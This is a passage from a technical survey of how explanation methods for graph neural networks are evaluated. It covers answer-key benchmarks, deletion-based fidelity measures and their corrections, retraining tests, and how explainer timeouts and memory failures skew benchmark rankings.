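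SubgraphX, which does not need gradients, found most of the patterns. It marks each atom as in or out, so its AUROC of 0.89 is the average of the share of pattern atoms it selected and the share of other atoms it left out. Because SubgraphX was slow, Matuszek and colleagues ran it on at most 100 molecules per model, with default settings. It did worse than GNNExplainer on the fluorine-and-carbonyl model, where the answer can be two separate pieces. Sometimes it found only one piece, and sometimes it selected most of the molecule to connect them.

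PGExplainer failed for a different reason. It scores a bond from the final vectors of the two atoms it connects, and in these models most final vectors are zero. It can't distinguish a relevant bond from an irrelevant one if both connect atoms whose final vectors are zero, however long it trains.

An explainer's success can also depend on how a model implements a rule. Matuszek and colleagues built four models that detect the same three-atom pattern. PGExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly for every molecule on one model, but for only 5% of molecules on another. Integrated Gradients ranked them perfectly for every molecule on the original model, but for only 7.6% on a version with redundant layers. A benchmark with one model per rule would miss such differences.

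WOMBAT shows that an explainer can fail even when the model isn't the cause, but it can't show how often this happens with trained GNNs. Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using it to rank explainers. Its patterns also leave out the rings and amino groups (primary amines) used as the standard answer for mutagenicity.

### Why social datasets have no answer key

IMDB-B and REDDIT-B have no comparable annotations. An IMDB-B graph's genre comes from information about the films, so no set of edges makes a network "romance" in the way six carbon atoms make a benzene ring. In REDDIT-B, discussions from the same type of forum can have many different shapes. Experts could mark the edges they find typical, but comparing explanations with those marks would measure plausibility.

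Other data about people also lack known explanations, including GraphXAI's graphs of bank clients, criminal defendants and credit card holders. Proszewska and colleagues write that in such fields a correct explanation is often unavailable or impossible to define, so researchers use measures like fidelity instead.

Xu and colleagues' results on REDDIT-B imply that their GIN used information about the number of neighbours, but this doesn't establish which edges a correct explanation should contain, because if a model relies on a user having 200 replies, no particular ten of them are the correct explanation.

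Comparisons between molecular and social graphs are limited because the claim that SubgraphX finds the right part of a molecule can be tested on Benzene or WOMBAT, but the same claim about a social network can only be tested by deletion. If an explainer scores well on molecules and badly on IMDB-B, the known-answer tests can't show whether the explainer is less faithful on IMDB-B or the deletion test is less reliable there.

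Researchers could add artificial labels to real social networks so that the answers are known, as B-XAIC does for molecules. One task might be detecting whether any three users all replied to each other. A model built by hand, like those in WOMBAT, could detect a user with at least five replies. Such tests would show whether explainers work on graphs with the size and shape of real social networks, but not what a model trained on film genres had learned.

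### Size, density and missing features

The words "molecular" and "social" also hide large differences within each group. The figures below come from the average graph sizes.

| Dataset | Edges per node | Share of possible pairs joined | Original node features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 1.0 | 7% | Yes |
| PROTEINS | 1.9 | 10% | Yes |
| IMDB-B | 4.9 | 52% | No |
| REDDIT-B | 1.2 | 0.5% | No |

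REDDIT-B has nearly the same number of edges per node as Mutagenicity and far fewer than IMDB-B, so a result on IMDB-B is weak evidence about REDDIT-B. Its graphs differ from molecules mainly in their size and in having very well-connected users, whereas a carbon atom can have at most four bonds.

Kosan and colleagues' results fit an explanation based on graph size and density better than one based on domain. Necessity and GNNExplainer's stability between seeds were both lowest on PROTEINS and IMDB-B. PROTEINS contains molecules and IMDB-B contains social networks, but the graphs in both have many more edges than the average small molecule.

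GraphXAI's generator allows a more controlled comparison because it makes every graph by the same process. Unfaithfulness was 60% lower when the planted shape was a triangle rather than a house. The triangle graphs also differed slightly in other settings, so the shape may not explain the whole 60% reduction. Explanations were 56% more faithful when the nodes in the correct explanation had similar features than when they had dissimilar ones. Both differences are large, but the graphs are neither molecular nor social.

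The generator provides less evidence about missing features. Unfaithfulness tended to rise as the share of informative features fell, but the differences were minimal. The test may have been too insensitive to detect more, since on the standard graph the best explainer's feature masks scored only 0.001 better than random ones. The test also always kept some informative features, whereas IMDB-B and REDDIT-B have none.

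WOMBAT's test with a fluorine-and-carbonyl model suggests how a lack of features could make explainers fail. The model's prediction depends on the fluorine having a neighbour, but not on which element that neighbour is. Integrated Gradients, Saliency and Shapley value sampling consistently failed to mark the neighbour as important, because they score features and only the neighbour's presence mattered. In a REDDIT-B graph where all users have the same features, the model can learn only from the connections between users. Methods that score features could therefore miss much of what it learns, while methods that remove edges should be less affected.

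Graph size, density and node features could plausibly explain most of the reported differences between molecular and social graphs, but no study has separated their effects on real data. A study could do this by giving molecules and social networks the same artificial task, matching them on size and density, and then hiding the node features in both.

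## Retraining the model and correcting for unfamiliar graphs

When the correct explanation isn't known, researchers have to test explainers by deleting parts of the graph, which produces graphs unlike those the model was trained on. A changed prediction may mean only that the model handles unfamiliar graphs badly, not that it relied on the deleted bonds.

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) reports clear signs of this problem in a GIN trained on mutagenicity data. The GIN's vectors for explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the GIN classified these fragments as non-toxic. This misclassification worsens an explanation's Fidelity- score, even if the GIN did rely on the same fragment inside the whole molecule. Amara et al. also deleted edges in the worst possible order, starting with those outside the annotated groups. Accuracy fell, although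 it should have held steady at first.

In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) construct a case where a perfect explanation scores zero on Fidelity+ minus Fidelity-. Each graph is a large random graph that also contains, with probability $q$, a cycle through all its nodes. The model predicts class 1 if the graph has the cycle and a normal number of edges, and class 0 otherwise. The cycle is the ideal explanation, but the model predicts class 0 both when the cycle is missing and when it appears alone, because it then has too few edges. Fidelity+ and Fidelity- therefore both equal $q$, and their difference is zero. Zheng and colleagues calculate that randomly chosen edges would score higher, at $2q-1$ when $q$ is above one half. By their own definitions, random edges should also score zero, since neither the chosen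 edges nor the rest would contain the whole cycle. Even if the scores are equal, the measure can't distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one.

One remedy is to retrain the model on the damaged graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Another is to keep the original model and delete much less of each graph.

### Retraining with and without the explanation

Kosan and colleagues included two retraining tests in GNNX-BENCH, which they call reproducibility. They train one new model on the explanations alone and another on what remains of each graph without its explanation, then divide each model's test accuracy by that of the original:

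$$R^{+} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on explanations}}{\text{original accuracy}}, \qquad R^{-} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the rest}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

If an explanation contained everything relevant to the class, $R^{+}$ would be close to 1 and $R^{-}$ would be low. But $R^{-}$ generally stayed close to 1, even with the ten top-ranked edges removed. $R^{+}$ mostly rose with the size of the explanation but tended to stay below 1.

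The tests don't support Kosan and colleagues' conclusion, in their appendix, that "the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the GNN predictions", because the retrained model may rely on different features from the original. For example, if mutagenic compounds tend to have both a nitro group and a certain ring, the original model may rely on the nitro group and the retrained one on the ring. In the main text, they conclude more cautiously that explainers capture some of the signals the model learned but not all the signals in the data.

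They give exact figures only for SubgraphX, and they call these unreliable because SubgraphX explained so few graphs.

| Dataset | $R^{+}$, one edge | $R^{+}$, ten edges | $R^{-}$, ten edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| NCI1 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| AIDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB-B | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.86 |

On MUTAG, $R^{+}$ fell from 1.08 with four edges to 0.11 with five. The averages and spreads are consistent with each run classifying either all or none of the test molecules correctly, as would happen if there were only one.

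The Mutagenicity result is also strange. A ratio of 1.11 implies about 97% accuracy from one bond per molecule, compared with 87% from the whole molecule. One bond can't contain more information about mutagenicity than the molecule it came from.

Information leakage may be part of the reason. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) gives it as a main objection to retraining. An explainer has access to the model's prediction when it selects edges. If it tends to select carbon-nitrogen bonds in molecules classified as mutagenic and carbon-carbon bonds in the others, a retrained model can learn the class from the type of bond, whether or not the original model used those bonds. Leakage alone shouldn't lift the ratio much above 1, so the small sample may also have contributed.

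### GInX-Eval

GInX-Eval removes edges in steps. For each explainer, Amara and colleagues delete the top-ranked 10% of edges from every training and test graph, then 20%, and so on. At each level $t$ they fine-tune the original model on the damaged training graphs, which means that they continue its training instead of starting again. They then measure its accuracy on the damaged test graphs:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t).$$

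A high score means that the model could not make up for the lost edges. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big].$$

EdgeRank is 0.20 if accuracy falls by 0.20 over the first 10% of deletions and then stays level, but 0.04 if the same fall doesn't happen until between 80% and 90% of deletions.

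Amara and colleagues tested a GIN on six graph-classification datasets, and a GAT on the four where it was accurate enough. They compared the explainers with three baselines that ranked edges randomly, by the annotation, or by its reverse. Fine-tuning worked as intended on BA-HouseGrid, an artificial dataset whose graphs contain either houses or grids. Deleting the irrelevant edges first no longer reduced accuracy, while deleting the annotated ones reduced it sharply.

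Deleting random edges hurt the model's performance more than deleting those chosen by two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, or by Occlusion, PGExplainer or RCExplainer. GNNExplainer was competitive with the random and annotated baselines and was among the best on EdgeRank. The paper is inconsistent about PGExplainer and RCExplainer, because a later passage describes both as doing well on GInX but ranking edges poorly.

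These results are weaker evidence against the explainers than they seem, because on every dataset except Benzene, random deletion did about as much damage as deleting the annotated edges. Where the test can't distinguish annotated edges from random ones, it can't show that an explainer is no better than chance, or that GNNExplainer is any better. On the mutagenicity data, deleting half of the edges at random lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from about 91% to 85%, so the remaining half still held most of the information.

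GInX-Eval changes the ranking of the explainers. When Amara and colleagues kept only the explanation and didn't fine-tune the model, gradient methods and Occlusion mostly scored higher than GNNExplainer. In GInX-Eval, those methods scored lower than GNNExplainer on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues treat this as evidence that plain deletion misleads, but GInX-Eval also removes the explanation instead of keeping it, so the reversal could partly reflect the difference between sufficiency and necessity. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, they would have to remove the same edges with and without it, a comparison they show for the baselines but not for the explainers.

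Deleting edges changed accuracy by around 0.1, while setting their weights to zero changed it by around 0.01. The study's GIN adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's vector instead of multiplying the two, so an edge with a weight of zero still carries a message.

### A retrained model is a different model

Suppose a model relies on the nitro group and GNNExplainer correctly highlights it. Once the group's bonds are removed, fine-tuning can teach the model to use the carbon rings instead. Accuracy then barely changes, so a faithful explanation looks uninformative. Retraining therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data, not what the original model used.

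A large fall in accuracy after retraining is more informative than a small one, so retraining can support an explanation but is unlikely to refute one. A large fall suggests that the original model used some of the deleted edges, because if it had relied only on the surviving edges, the fine-tuned model could have kept using them. The fall could also occur because the fine-tuning went badly or the deletion disrupted the surviving messages.

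### Robust Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues wanted a measure that works without retraining, because people often have to explain models that they can't change. Robust Fidelity deletes small random parts of the graph and averages the results. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. Then

$$\text{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[p(G_i) - p(G_i \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S_i))\big],$$

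$$\text{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[p(G_i) - p(S_i \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G_i \setminus S_i))\big].$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true label. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ by default, so Robust Fidelity+ removes about 10% of the explanation, and Robust Fidelity- keeps the explanation and about 90% of the rest of the graph. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ recovers the ordinary measures. They average over 50 random draws per graph.

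In the 8-bond molecule, deleting all three of explainer A's bonds lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.40. Suppose that losing any one of them lowers it to 0.70 and losing any two lowers it to 0.50. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the score is:

| Bonds removed | Chance | Fall in probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.20 | 0.0486 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.40 | 0.0108 |
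| 3 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

The total is 0.06, compared with an ordinary Fidelity+ of 0.50. Low values are normal for this measure, so only comparisons between explainers are meaningful.

Most of the 0.06 comes from deleting one bond at a time, which is a weakness when bonds are redundant. If any one of the three bonds were enough to preserve the prediction, the probability would fall only when all three were missing. Robust Fidelity+ would then be 0.0005, even though removing the whole explanation would lower the probability as much as before.

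Zheng and colleagues tested the measure by making annotated patterns steadily worse, removing up to 90% of the correct edges and adding up to 90% of the others. They then checked whether each measure ranked the resulting patterns correctly. The table gives the rank correlation with the correct order, with signs changed where necessary so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal.

| Model and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Robust Fidelity- |
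|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | 0.19 | 1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | −0.23 | 0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

Their "MUTAG" dataset has 4,337 molecules, so it is actually Mutagenicity. Plain deletion worked well on this dataset with a GIN but was nearly useless with a GCN, although the two models had almost the same accuracy. Unfamiliar graphs therefore seem to do more harm with some models than with others.

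In one mutagenic molecule, the GCN's score fell by 0.63 when only the annotated group remained, but didn't fall when only a deliberately wrong explanation remained. Ordinary Fidelity- therefore rated the wrong explanation better, while Robust Fidelity- rated the annotated group better, by 0.30 to 0.35.

On Tree-Grid, every measure ranked the GIN's explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the GIN's limited ability to generalise in node classification, but it classified 97% of the test nodes correctly. The GIN may have learned a rule that doesn't need the whole grid. The test assumes the annotation is correct, so Faber and colleagues' objection to answer keys applies here too. If the GCN doesn't rely on amino and nitro groups, a measure that always favours them measures plausibility.

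Each near-perfect correlation is based on only six levels of quality, averaged over many graphs, so it doesn't show that the measure is reliable for a single molecule. The results also depend on deleting very little. On Tree-Cycles, Robust Fidelity+ began to rank explanations the wrong way round once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2, and a user without annotations would have no way to notice.

Zheng and colleagues tested only these degraded patterns, so their results can't show whether GNNExplainer or SubgraphX would rank higher or lower if a benchmark switched to Robust Fidelity.

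### F-Fidelity

Small deletions don't help if a model is sensitive to small changes, and 10% of a large explanation can still be many edges. F-Fidelity, from largely the same group, addresses both problems by limiting deletion and fine-tuning the model.

Zheng and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fraction $\beta$ of each input. This teaches the copy to handle incomplete inputs, and because the parts are chosen at random, no information from an explainer can leak into the training. The same copy works for every explainer, whereas GInX-Eval needs a new round of fine-tuning for each explainer at each level of removal.

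They then apply Robust Fidelity to the copy, but never delete more than it saw missing during fine-tuning. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation of size $s$, the shares to delete from the explanation and from the rest are

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\!\Big(\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}},\, \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big), \qquad \alpha^{-} = \min\!\Big(\alpha^{-}_{\text{orig}},\, \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\Big).$$

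Here $\alpha^{-}$ is the share deleted, whereas $\alpha_2$ in the earlier paper was the share kept. For example, if a molecule has 30 bonds, its explanation has 10 bonds and $\beta = 0.1$, at most three bonds can be deleted. This limit lowers $\alpha^{+}$ from 0.5 to 0.3 when the user asks to delete half of the explanation, and $\alpha^{-}$ from 0.5 to 0.15 when the user asks to delete half of the other 20 bonds.

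The main experiments use images, time series and text instead of graphs. Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods, mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, and checked whether each measure ranked the noisier explanations lower. They also tested ROAR, an earlier method for images that retrains the model for each explainer. GInX-Eval builds on ROAR. The table shows how well each measure recovered the correct order when it removed the most important features, where 1 is again a perfect score.

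| Data and explainer | Plain Fidelity+ | ROAR | Robust Fidelity+ | F-Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, Integrated Gradients | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain photographs, and Boiler contains sensor readings from heating equipment. F-Fidelity clearly improved on Robust Fidelity in only one of these four rows. When the test kept the important features instead, all four measures ranked the image explanations perfectly, so plain deletion needed no correction there. But on Boiler, plain Fidelity- scored 0.22 and F-Fidelity- scored 0.86.

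ROAR's failures on GradCAM suggest that GInX-Eval could fail too, although results on images may not apply to molecules. The test also assumes that GradCAM's original explanations were good. If they were poor, adding noise might not make them less faithful.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that F-Fidelity+ can help find the right size for an explanation. The proof assumes that the explainer ranks elements correctly by their Shapley values and that the elements fall into tiers of equal importance. If the top tier has $c$ elements, the score rises until the explanation reaches size $c$, and it falls once the size exceeds both $c$ and $\beta n/\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}}$. In the 30-bond molecule with $\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}} = 0.5$, $\beta n/\alpha^{+}_{\text{orig}}$ is 6 bonds. If the top tier had 10 bonds, the score would peak at exactly 10, but if it had 3, the peak could lie anywhere from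 3 to 6.

When applied to molecules, the method could give small explanations a score of zero. Its formula rounds down the number of elements to delete, so at a share of 10%, it would delete nothing from an explanation with fewer than ten edges. Fine-tuning on graphs with randomly deleted elements could also lead the copy to spread its reliance across redundant bonds. The copy would then differ from the model being explained, though probably less than a model retrained without its most important edges would.

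### Judging explanations by generalisation

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (February 2026) uses unfamiliar graphs as the test. These are whole graphs that differ naturally from the training data, such as heavier molecules, rather than fragments left by deletion. The idea is that a model should perform better on them if it has learned from the part of the graph that causes the label.

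The procedure divides a dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight and trains an ordinary GNN on one group. An explainer then marks the top 30% of nodes in each graph. The method looks for the connected fragment that appears most often among these explanations and marks every occurrence of it as important. A new GNN trains on the same group with a penalty for being sensitive to any other node. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage gain in accuracy on the other groups:

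$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%.$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the score is 5%.

On a set of 4,592 mutagenicity molecules, guiding a GAT with the annotated groups improved generalisation by 2.7% to 10.4%, depending on the training group. Most of the eight explainers also improved it, but by much less. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, made generalisation worse for two of the four training groups. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, even the annotated answer had a negative score for two training groups when the model was a GIN, so a correct explanation can fail this test.

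A score of zero may not reflect the explainer's quality. On an artificial dataset of triangles, many explainers scored zero because their most common fragment was a simple path of three nodes. Such paths occur throughout the graph, so the method marked every node as important, and the guided training was identical to ordinary training. The score also depends on one typical fragment rather than each molecule's explanation, which penalises an explainer that correctly finds different reasons in different molecules.

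The reported gains are probably also too high, because each score is the largest gain among the three other groups. If guidance had no effect and the three differences were independent noise, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight.

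## Explainers that run out of time or memory

Some explainers don't finish every graph in a benchmark, and researchers can score them only on the graphs they finish. SubgraphX tends to run out of time and CLEAR out of memory, mostly on larger graphs. Explainers also tend to score lower on larger graphs, so leaving out the unfinished ones can make an explainer look better than it is.

### Where results are missing

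Kosan and colleagues took about 26.5 hours to run SubgraphX on 435 Mutagenicity molecules, or 219 seconds per molecule. At that rate, all 4,337 molecules would have taken 11 days, so they ran SubgraphX only on each dataset's test graphs. They warn that using only these graphs may bias the results or add noise. If the split was random, noise is the bigger concern. With a sufficiency of 0.80, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points for 435 molecules and 9 points for the roughly 19 in MUTAG's test set.

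CLEAR ran out of memory on Mutagenicity, PROTEINS and ogbg-molhiv, whose graphs average more than 25 nodes, compared with fewer than 20 in the three datasets it finished. The number of edges seems to matter less, since CLEAR finished IMDB-B, which has the most edges per graph of the six. This fits CLEAR's design, in which the decoder assigns a probability to every pair of nodes. An average Mutagenicity molecule has only 435 pairs, though, so a few very large molecules probably caused the failure. A molecule with 300 atoms would have about 45,000 pairs, and if the code pads every graph to the size of the largest, each molecule would need memory for that many pairs.

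Kosan and colleagues used a computer with four V100 graphics cards. They list 128 GB of memory for each, but this is probably the total, since a V100 has at most 32 GB. Their sufficiency plots for factual explainers omit any method that ran out of memory on a dataset, so a failure appears as a missing curve rather than a low one.

Di Mauro and colleagues did not run SubgraphX to completion on REDDIT-B with a GCN or on Mutagenicity with a GATv2. They give no reason, but each dataset-model pair required up to 2,000 explanations across its 40 trained models, which would take about five days at 219 seconds each. GNNExplainer finished all 11 pairs, with five restarts per graph. REDDIT-B was the only social dataset, so the comparison with SubgraphX covers no social graphs. The study also excluded graphs with more than 4,000 arcs for every method, which removed the largest REDDIT-B discussions.

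Like CLEAR, OrphicX has run out of memory. *GNNShap* (2024) reports that this explainer, which needs training first, did so on the Coauthor datasets, networks of researchers who have published together.

### Why SubgraphX is slow

SubgraphX looks for the best connected subgraph, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PaGE-Link*, put the number of connected subgraphs with at most $B$ nodes at

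$$\Theta\big(|V|\,\hat{D}^{\,2B-2}\big),$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the graph and $\hat{D}$ is the highest degree. Every connected subgraph contains a tree that joins all its nodes. Walking along each of the tree's $B-1$ edges and back takes $2B-2$ steps, with at most $\hat{D}$ choices at each step.

This argument gives only an upper limit on the number of subgraphs. For six-atom subgraphs of a 30-atom molecule with at most four bonds per atom, the formula gives 31 million, but there are only 593,775 ways to choose six atoms, connected or not. Zhang and colleagues also treat the formula as SubgraphX's running time, as if SubgraphX examined every candidate, but it follows only 20 paths through them. They left SubgraphX out of their experiments because of the computation it requires. That may have been reasonable for their large, dense graphs, but the formula doesn't show how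 long SubgraphX would have taken.

The published settings give a better estimate. With 12 possible removals to score, each pruning step takes up to 2,400 runs of the model. Pruning a molecule from 30 atoms to 10, one atom at a time, takes 20 steps, or up to 48,000 runs for one path. The other 19 paths can reuse scores where they overlap with earlier ones, so the total is between 48,000 and 960,000 runs. GNNExplainer typically takes 100 optimisation steps, the default according to *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022), with one forward and one backward pass through the model per step.

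The gap widens on larger graphs. According to *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the computation needed for a forward and backward pass grows in proportion to the number of edges. An average REDDIT-B discussion has 16 times as many edges as an average Mutagenicity molecule, so each GNNExplainer step should take about 16 times as long. SubgraphX also needs more steps, since pruning 430 users to 10 takes about 420 steps instead of 20. Its running time would therefore grow by a factor of more than 300, from 219 seconds to about 20 hours for one discussion. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because a graphics card handles small graphs inefficiently and may not slow down in proportion.

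SubgraphX would be far slower without sampling. If 15 other atoms were within reach of a candidate, it would have to try 32,768 coalitions instead of 100. Computing exact Shapley values for the BBBP molecules took Yuan and colleagues more than 10 hours, compared with 77.8 seconds per molecule for SubgraphX.

They also report that SubgraphX was 11 times faster than a version that sampled from all the atoms, which took 865 seconds. They credit the speedup to ignoring atoms more than three steps away. However, the slower version used 1,000 samples and SubgraphX used 100, which could account for nearly all of the difference. Ignoring distant atoms may save very little time on molecules this small.

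The order of pruning matters more. Removing the atoms with the fewest bonds first took 107 seconds per molecule and gave a Fidelity+ of 0.66, while removing those with the most bonds first took 22 seconds and gave 0.61. Cutting a well-connected atom often splits the molecule, so SubgraphX can discard many atoms in one step. This shortens the search path but skips many subgraphs in between. Giving up 0.05 of Fidelity+ for a fivefold gain in speed seems worthwhile when the search would otherwise not finish.

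### Why reported times disagree

The time per graph varies greatly between papers. *GOAt* (2024) and *BetaExplainer* (2024) each introduce a new explainer and time SubgraphX and GNNExplainer for comparison. Serra and Niepert give SubgraphX's total time for each test set, so the table shows that total divided by the number of graphs. Their mutagenicity dataset, MUTAG₀, has 223 test molecules.

| Study | Dataset | SubgraphX, seconds | GNNExplainer, seconds | Ratio |
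|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | BBBP | 77.8 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| Serra and Niepert | MUTAG₀ | 115 | – | – |
| Serra and Niepert | BA-2Motifs | 35 | – | – |
| Kosan and colleagues | Mutagenicity | 219 | – | – |
| *GOAt* | Mutagenicity | 420 | 1.43 | 294 |
| *GOAt* | NCI1 | 542 | 1.44 | 376 |
| *GOAt* | BA-2Motifs | 95 | 1.16 | 82 |
| *BetaExplainer* | SG-BASE | 20.1 | 2.09 | 9.6 |
| *BetaExplainer* | SG-HETEROPHILIC | 0.46 | 3.35 | 0.14 |

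Mahlau and colleagues found that SubgraphX took about seven times as long as GNNExplainer, which is within their tenfold limit. SubgraphX stays within that limit in two of these studies but far exceeds it in *GOAt*.

Much of the disagreement comes from the times reported for GNNExplainer. It took 16.2 seconds per molecule in the SubgraphX paper but 1.43 seconds in *GOAt*, on slightly larger molecules. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* reports 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per node for 100 steps. GNNExplainer therefore seems unusually slow in the SubgraphX paper, perhaps because it took more steps. SubgraphX's 77.8 seconds is about five times GNNExplainer's time in that paper, but 54 times its time in *GOAt*.

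An explainer that runs the model more times can still finish sooner if it does those runs in parallel. SubgraphX can run the coalitions for one candidate in parallel on a graphics card, whereas each GNNExplainer step depends on the one before. *GNNShap*, which also estimates Shapley values, was faster than GNNExplainer even with 50,000 samples because it ran them in parallel.

SubgraphX was the faster of the two on five of the seven artificial datasets in *BetaExplainer*. The graphs and settings differ from those in the molecular studies, and a fast run may also mean a shallow search. *From Text to Graph* (2025) points out that using the same SubgraphX settings for a whole dataset can give large graphs too few iterations. SubgraphX then finishes but produces a poor explanation, and completion rates don't measure explanation quality.

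Averages also don't show how much the times vary. In *GOAt*, SubgraphX took an average of 420 seconds per Mutagenicity molecule, with a spread of 656 seconds. Times can't be negative, so a spread larger than the average implies that a few molecules took much longer than the rest, and these are the ones a time limit removes.

### How missing results change a ranking

In an example with invented numbers, counterfactual explainers A and B are tested on the same 100 graphs, 60 small and 40 large, and B runs out of time on all the large ones.

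| Explainer | Small graphs flipped | Large graphs flipped | Reported flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 60 (70%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 50% |
| B | 39 of 60 (65%) | Not finished | 65% |

A did better than B on every group of graphs that both explainers finished. A's average is 15 points lower only because it includes the large graphs, which B did not finish.

B might still be the better method if given unlimited time. Its true flip rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%, and would have exceeded 50% if B had finished and flipped more than 11 of the large graphs. But a user with the same time limit would get 39 counterfactuals from B and 50 from A.

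In the GNNX-BENCH results, the ranking of CLEAR and CF² depends on how memory failures are counted. On the three datasets that CLEAR finished, its flip rate averaged 22%, compared with 10% for CF². If CLEAR's three memory failures count as zero, its average over all six datasets is 11%, below CF²'s 14%. Kosan and colleagues avoid the problem by not averaging across datasets, but anyone who summarises their table in one number per explainer has to choose between these rankings.

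The same choice arises when a method covers only one kind of graph. A SubgraphX average that includes molecules but not REDDIT-B isn't comparable to a GNNExplainer average that includes both.

### How to report unfinished runs

The simplest remedy is to compare explainers on the graphs that all of them finished. In the invented example, this gives 70% for A and 65% for B, which is fair but covers only small graphs. The slowest explainer also determines which graphs are included. If one of eight explainers fails on every graph with more than 50 edges, the shared set can't show how the other seven handle larger graphs. Comparing each pair of explainers on the graphs that both finished would keep more of the data.

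Stating a time limit makes the failures interpretable, but it matters whether the limit applies to the whole run or to each graph. The SubgraphX run on Mutagenicity would have exceeded a 24-hour limit by two and a half hours. A table that left out unfinished runs would then have no SubgraphX result for this dataset, even though SubgraphX could have explained about 394 of the 435 molecules in that time. A limit per graph would preserve those results. Benchmarks should report the limit with the hardware, the settings and the share of graphs completed, preferably broken down by graph size.

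Research on subgraph matching, the search for copies of a small graph inside a large one, has dealt with this problem for longer. *GuP* (2023) notes that average times depend heavily on the time limit, because a short limit hides how long the slowest searches take, while a long one lets them dominate the average. It therefore reports how many searches took more than a second, a minute and an hour. *An Efficient Pruning Process with Locality Aware Exploration and Dynamic Graph Editing* (2021) stops each search after five minutes, reports how many were unsolved and counts each of those as five minutes in the average.

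Competitions between solvers for logic problems often penalise failures more heavily. The PAR-2 score, for example, counts an unsolved problem as twice the time limit. Suppose an explainer takes 10 seconds on each of nine graphs and fails to finish a tenth graph within the 300-second limit. Its average time is 10 seconds over the finished graphs, 39 seconds if the failure counts as 300, and 69 seconds under PAR-2. The factor of two is arbitrary, but it means an explainer can't lower its average by failing to finish.

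Penalties are harder to set for faithfulness. Counting an unfinished graph as "not flipped" makes sense for a flip rate, since the user gets no counterfactual. Assigning a Fidelity+ of zero makes less sense, because a finished explanation can score below zero and would then rank below a missing one. An alternative is to assign the score of a low-compute fallback such as Saliency, which a user would probably try next.

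Benchmarks can also give every explainer the same budget and compare the explanations. *RACE* (2026) does this for a counterfactual explainer on graphs with several types of node or edge, recording the best edit found after 8 to 128 runs of the model. On ACM, a citation dataset, the average share of edges changed fell from 0.49 to 0.11 as the budget grew, while the share of predictions flipped stayed the same. A simpler version of the search stopped improving after at most 16 runs. Plotting these results against the budget shows which method is better at each budget, and requires only one long search per graph.

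SubgraphX and GNNExplainer need to be compared under an equal compute budget. At the speeds reported in *GOAt*, GNNExplainer could restart 294 times in the time SubgraphX takes to explain one Mutagenicity molecule, and then keep the mask with the lowest loss. Comparing SubgraphX with a single GNNExplainer run therefore can't show whether SubgraphX's search is a good use of the extra time. The budget would have to be set in seconds as well as model runs, because SubgraphX's runs are easier to parallelize and need no backward pass.

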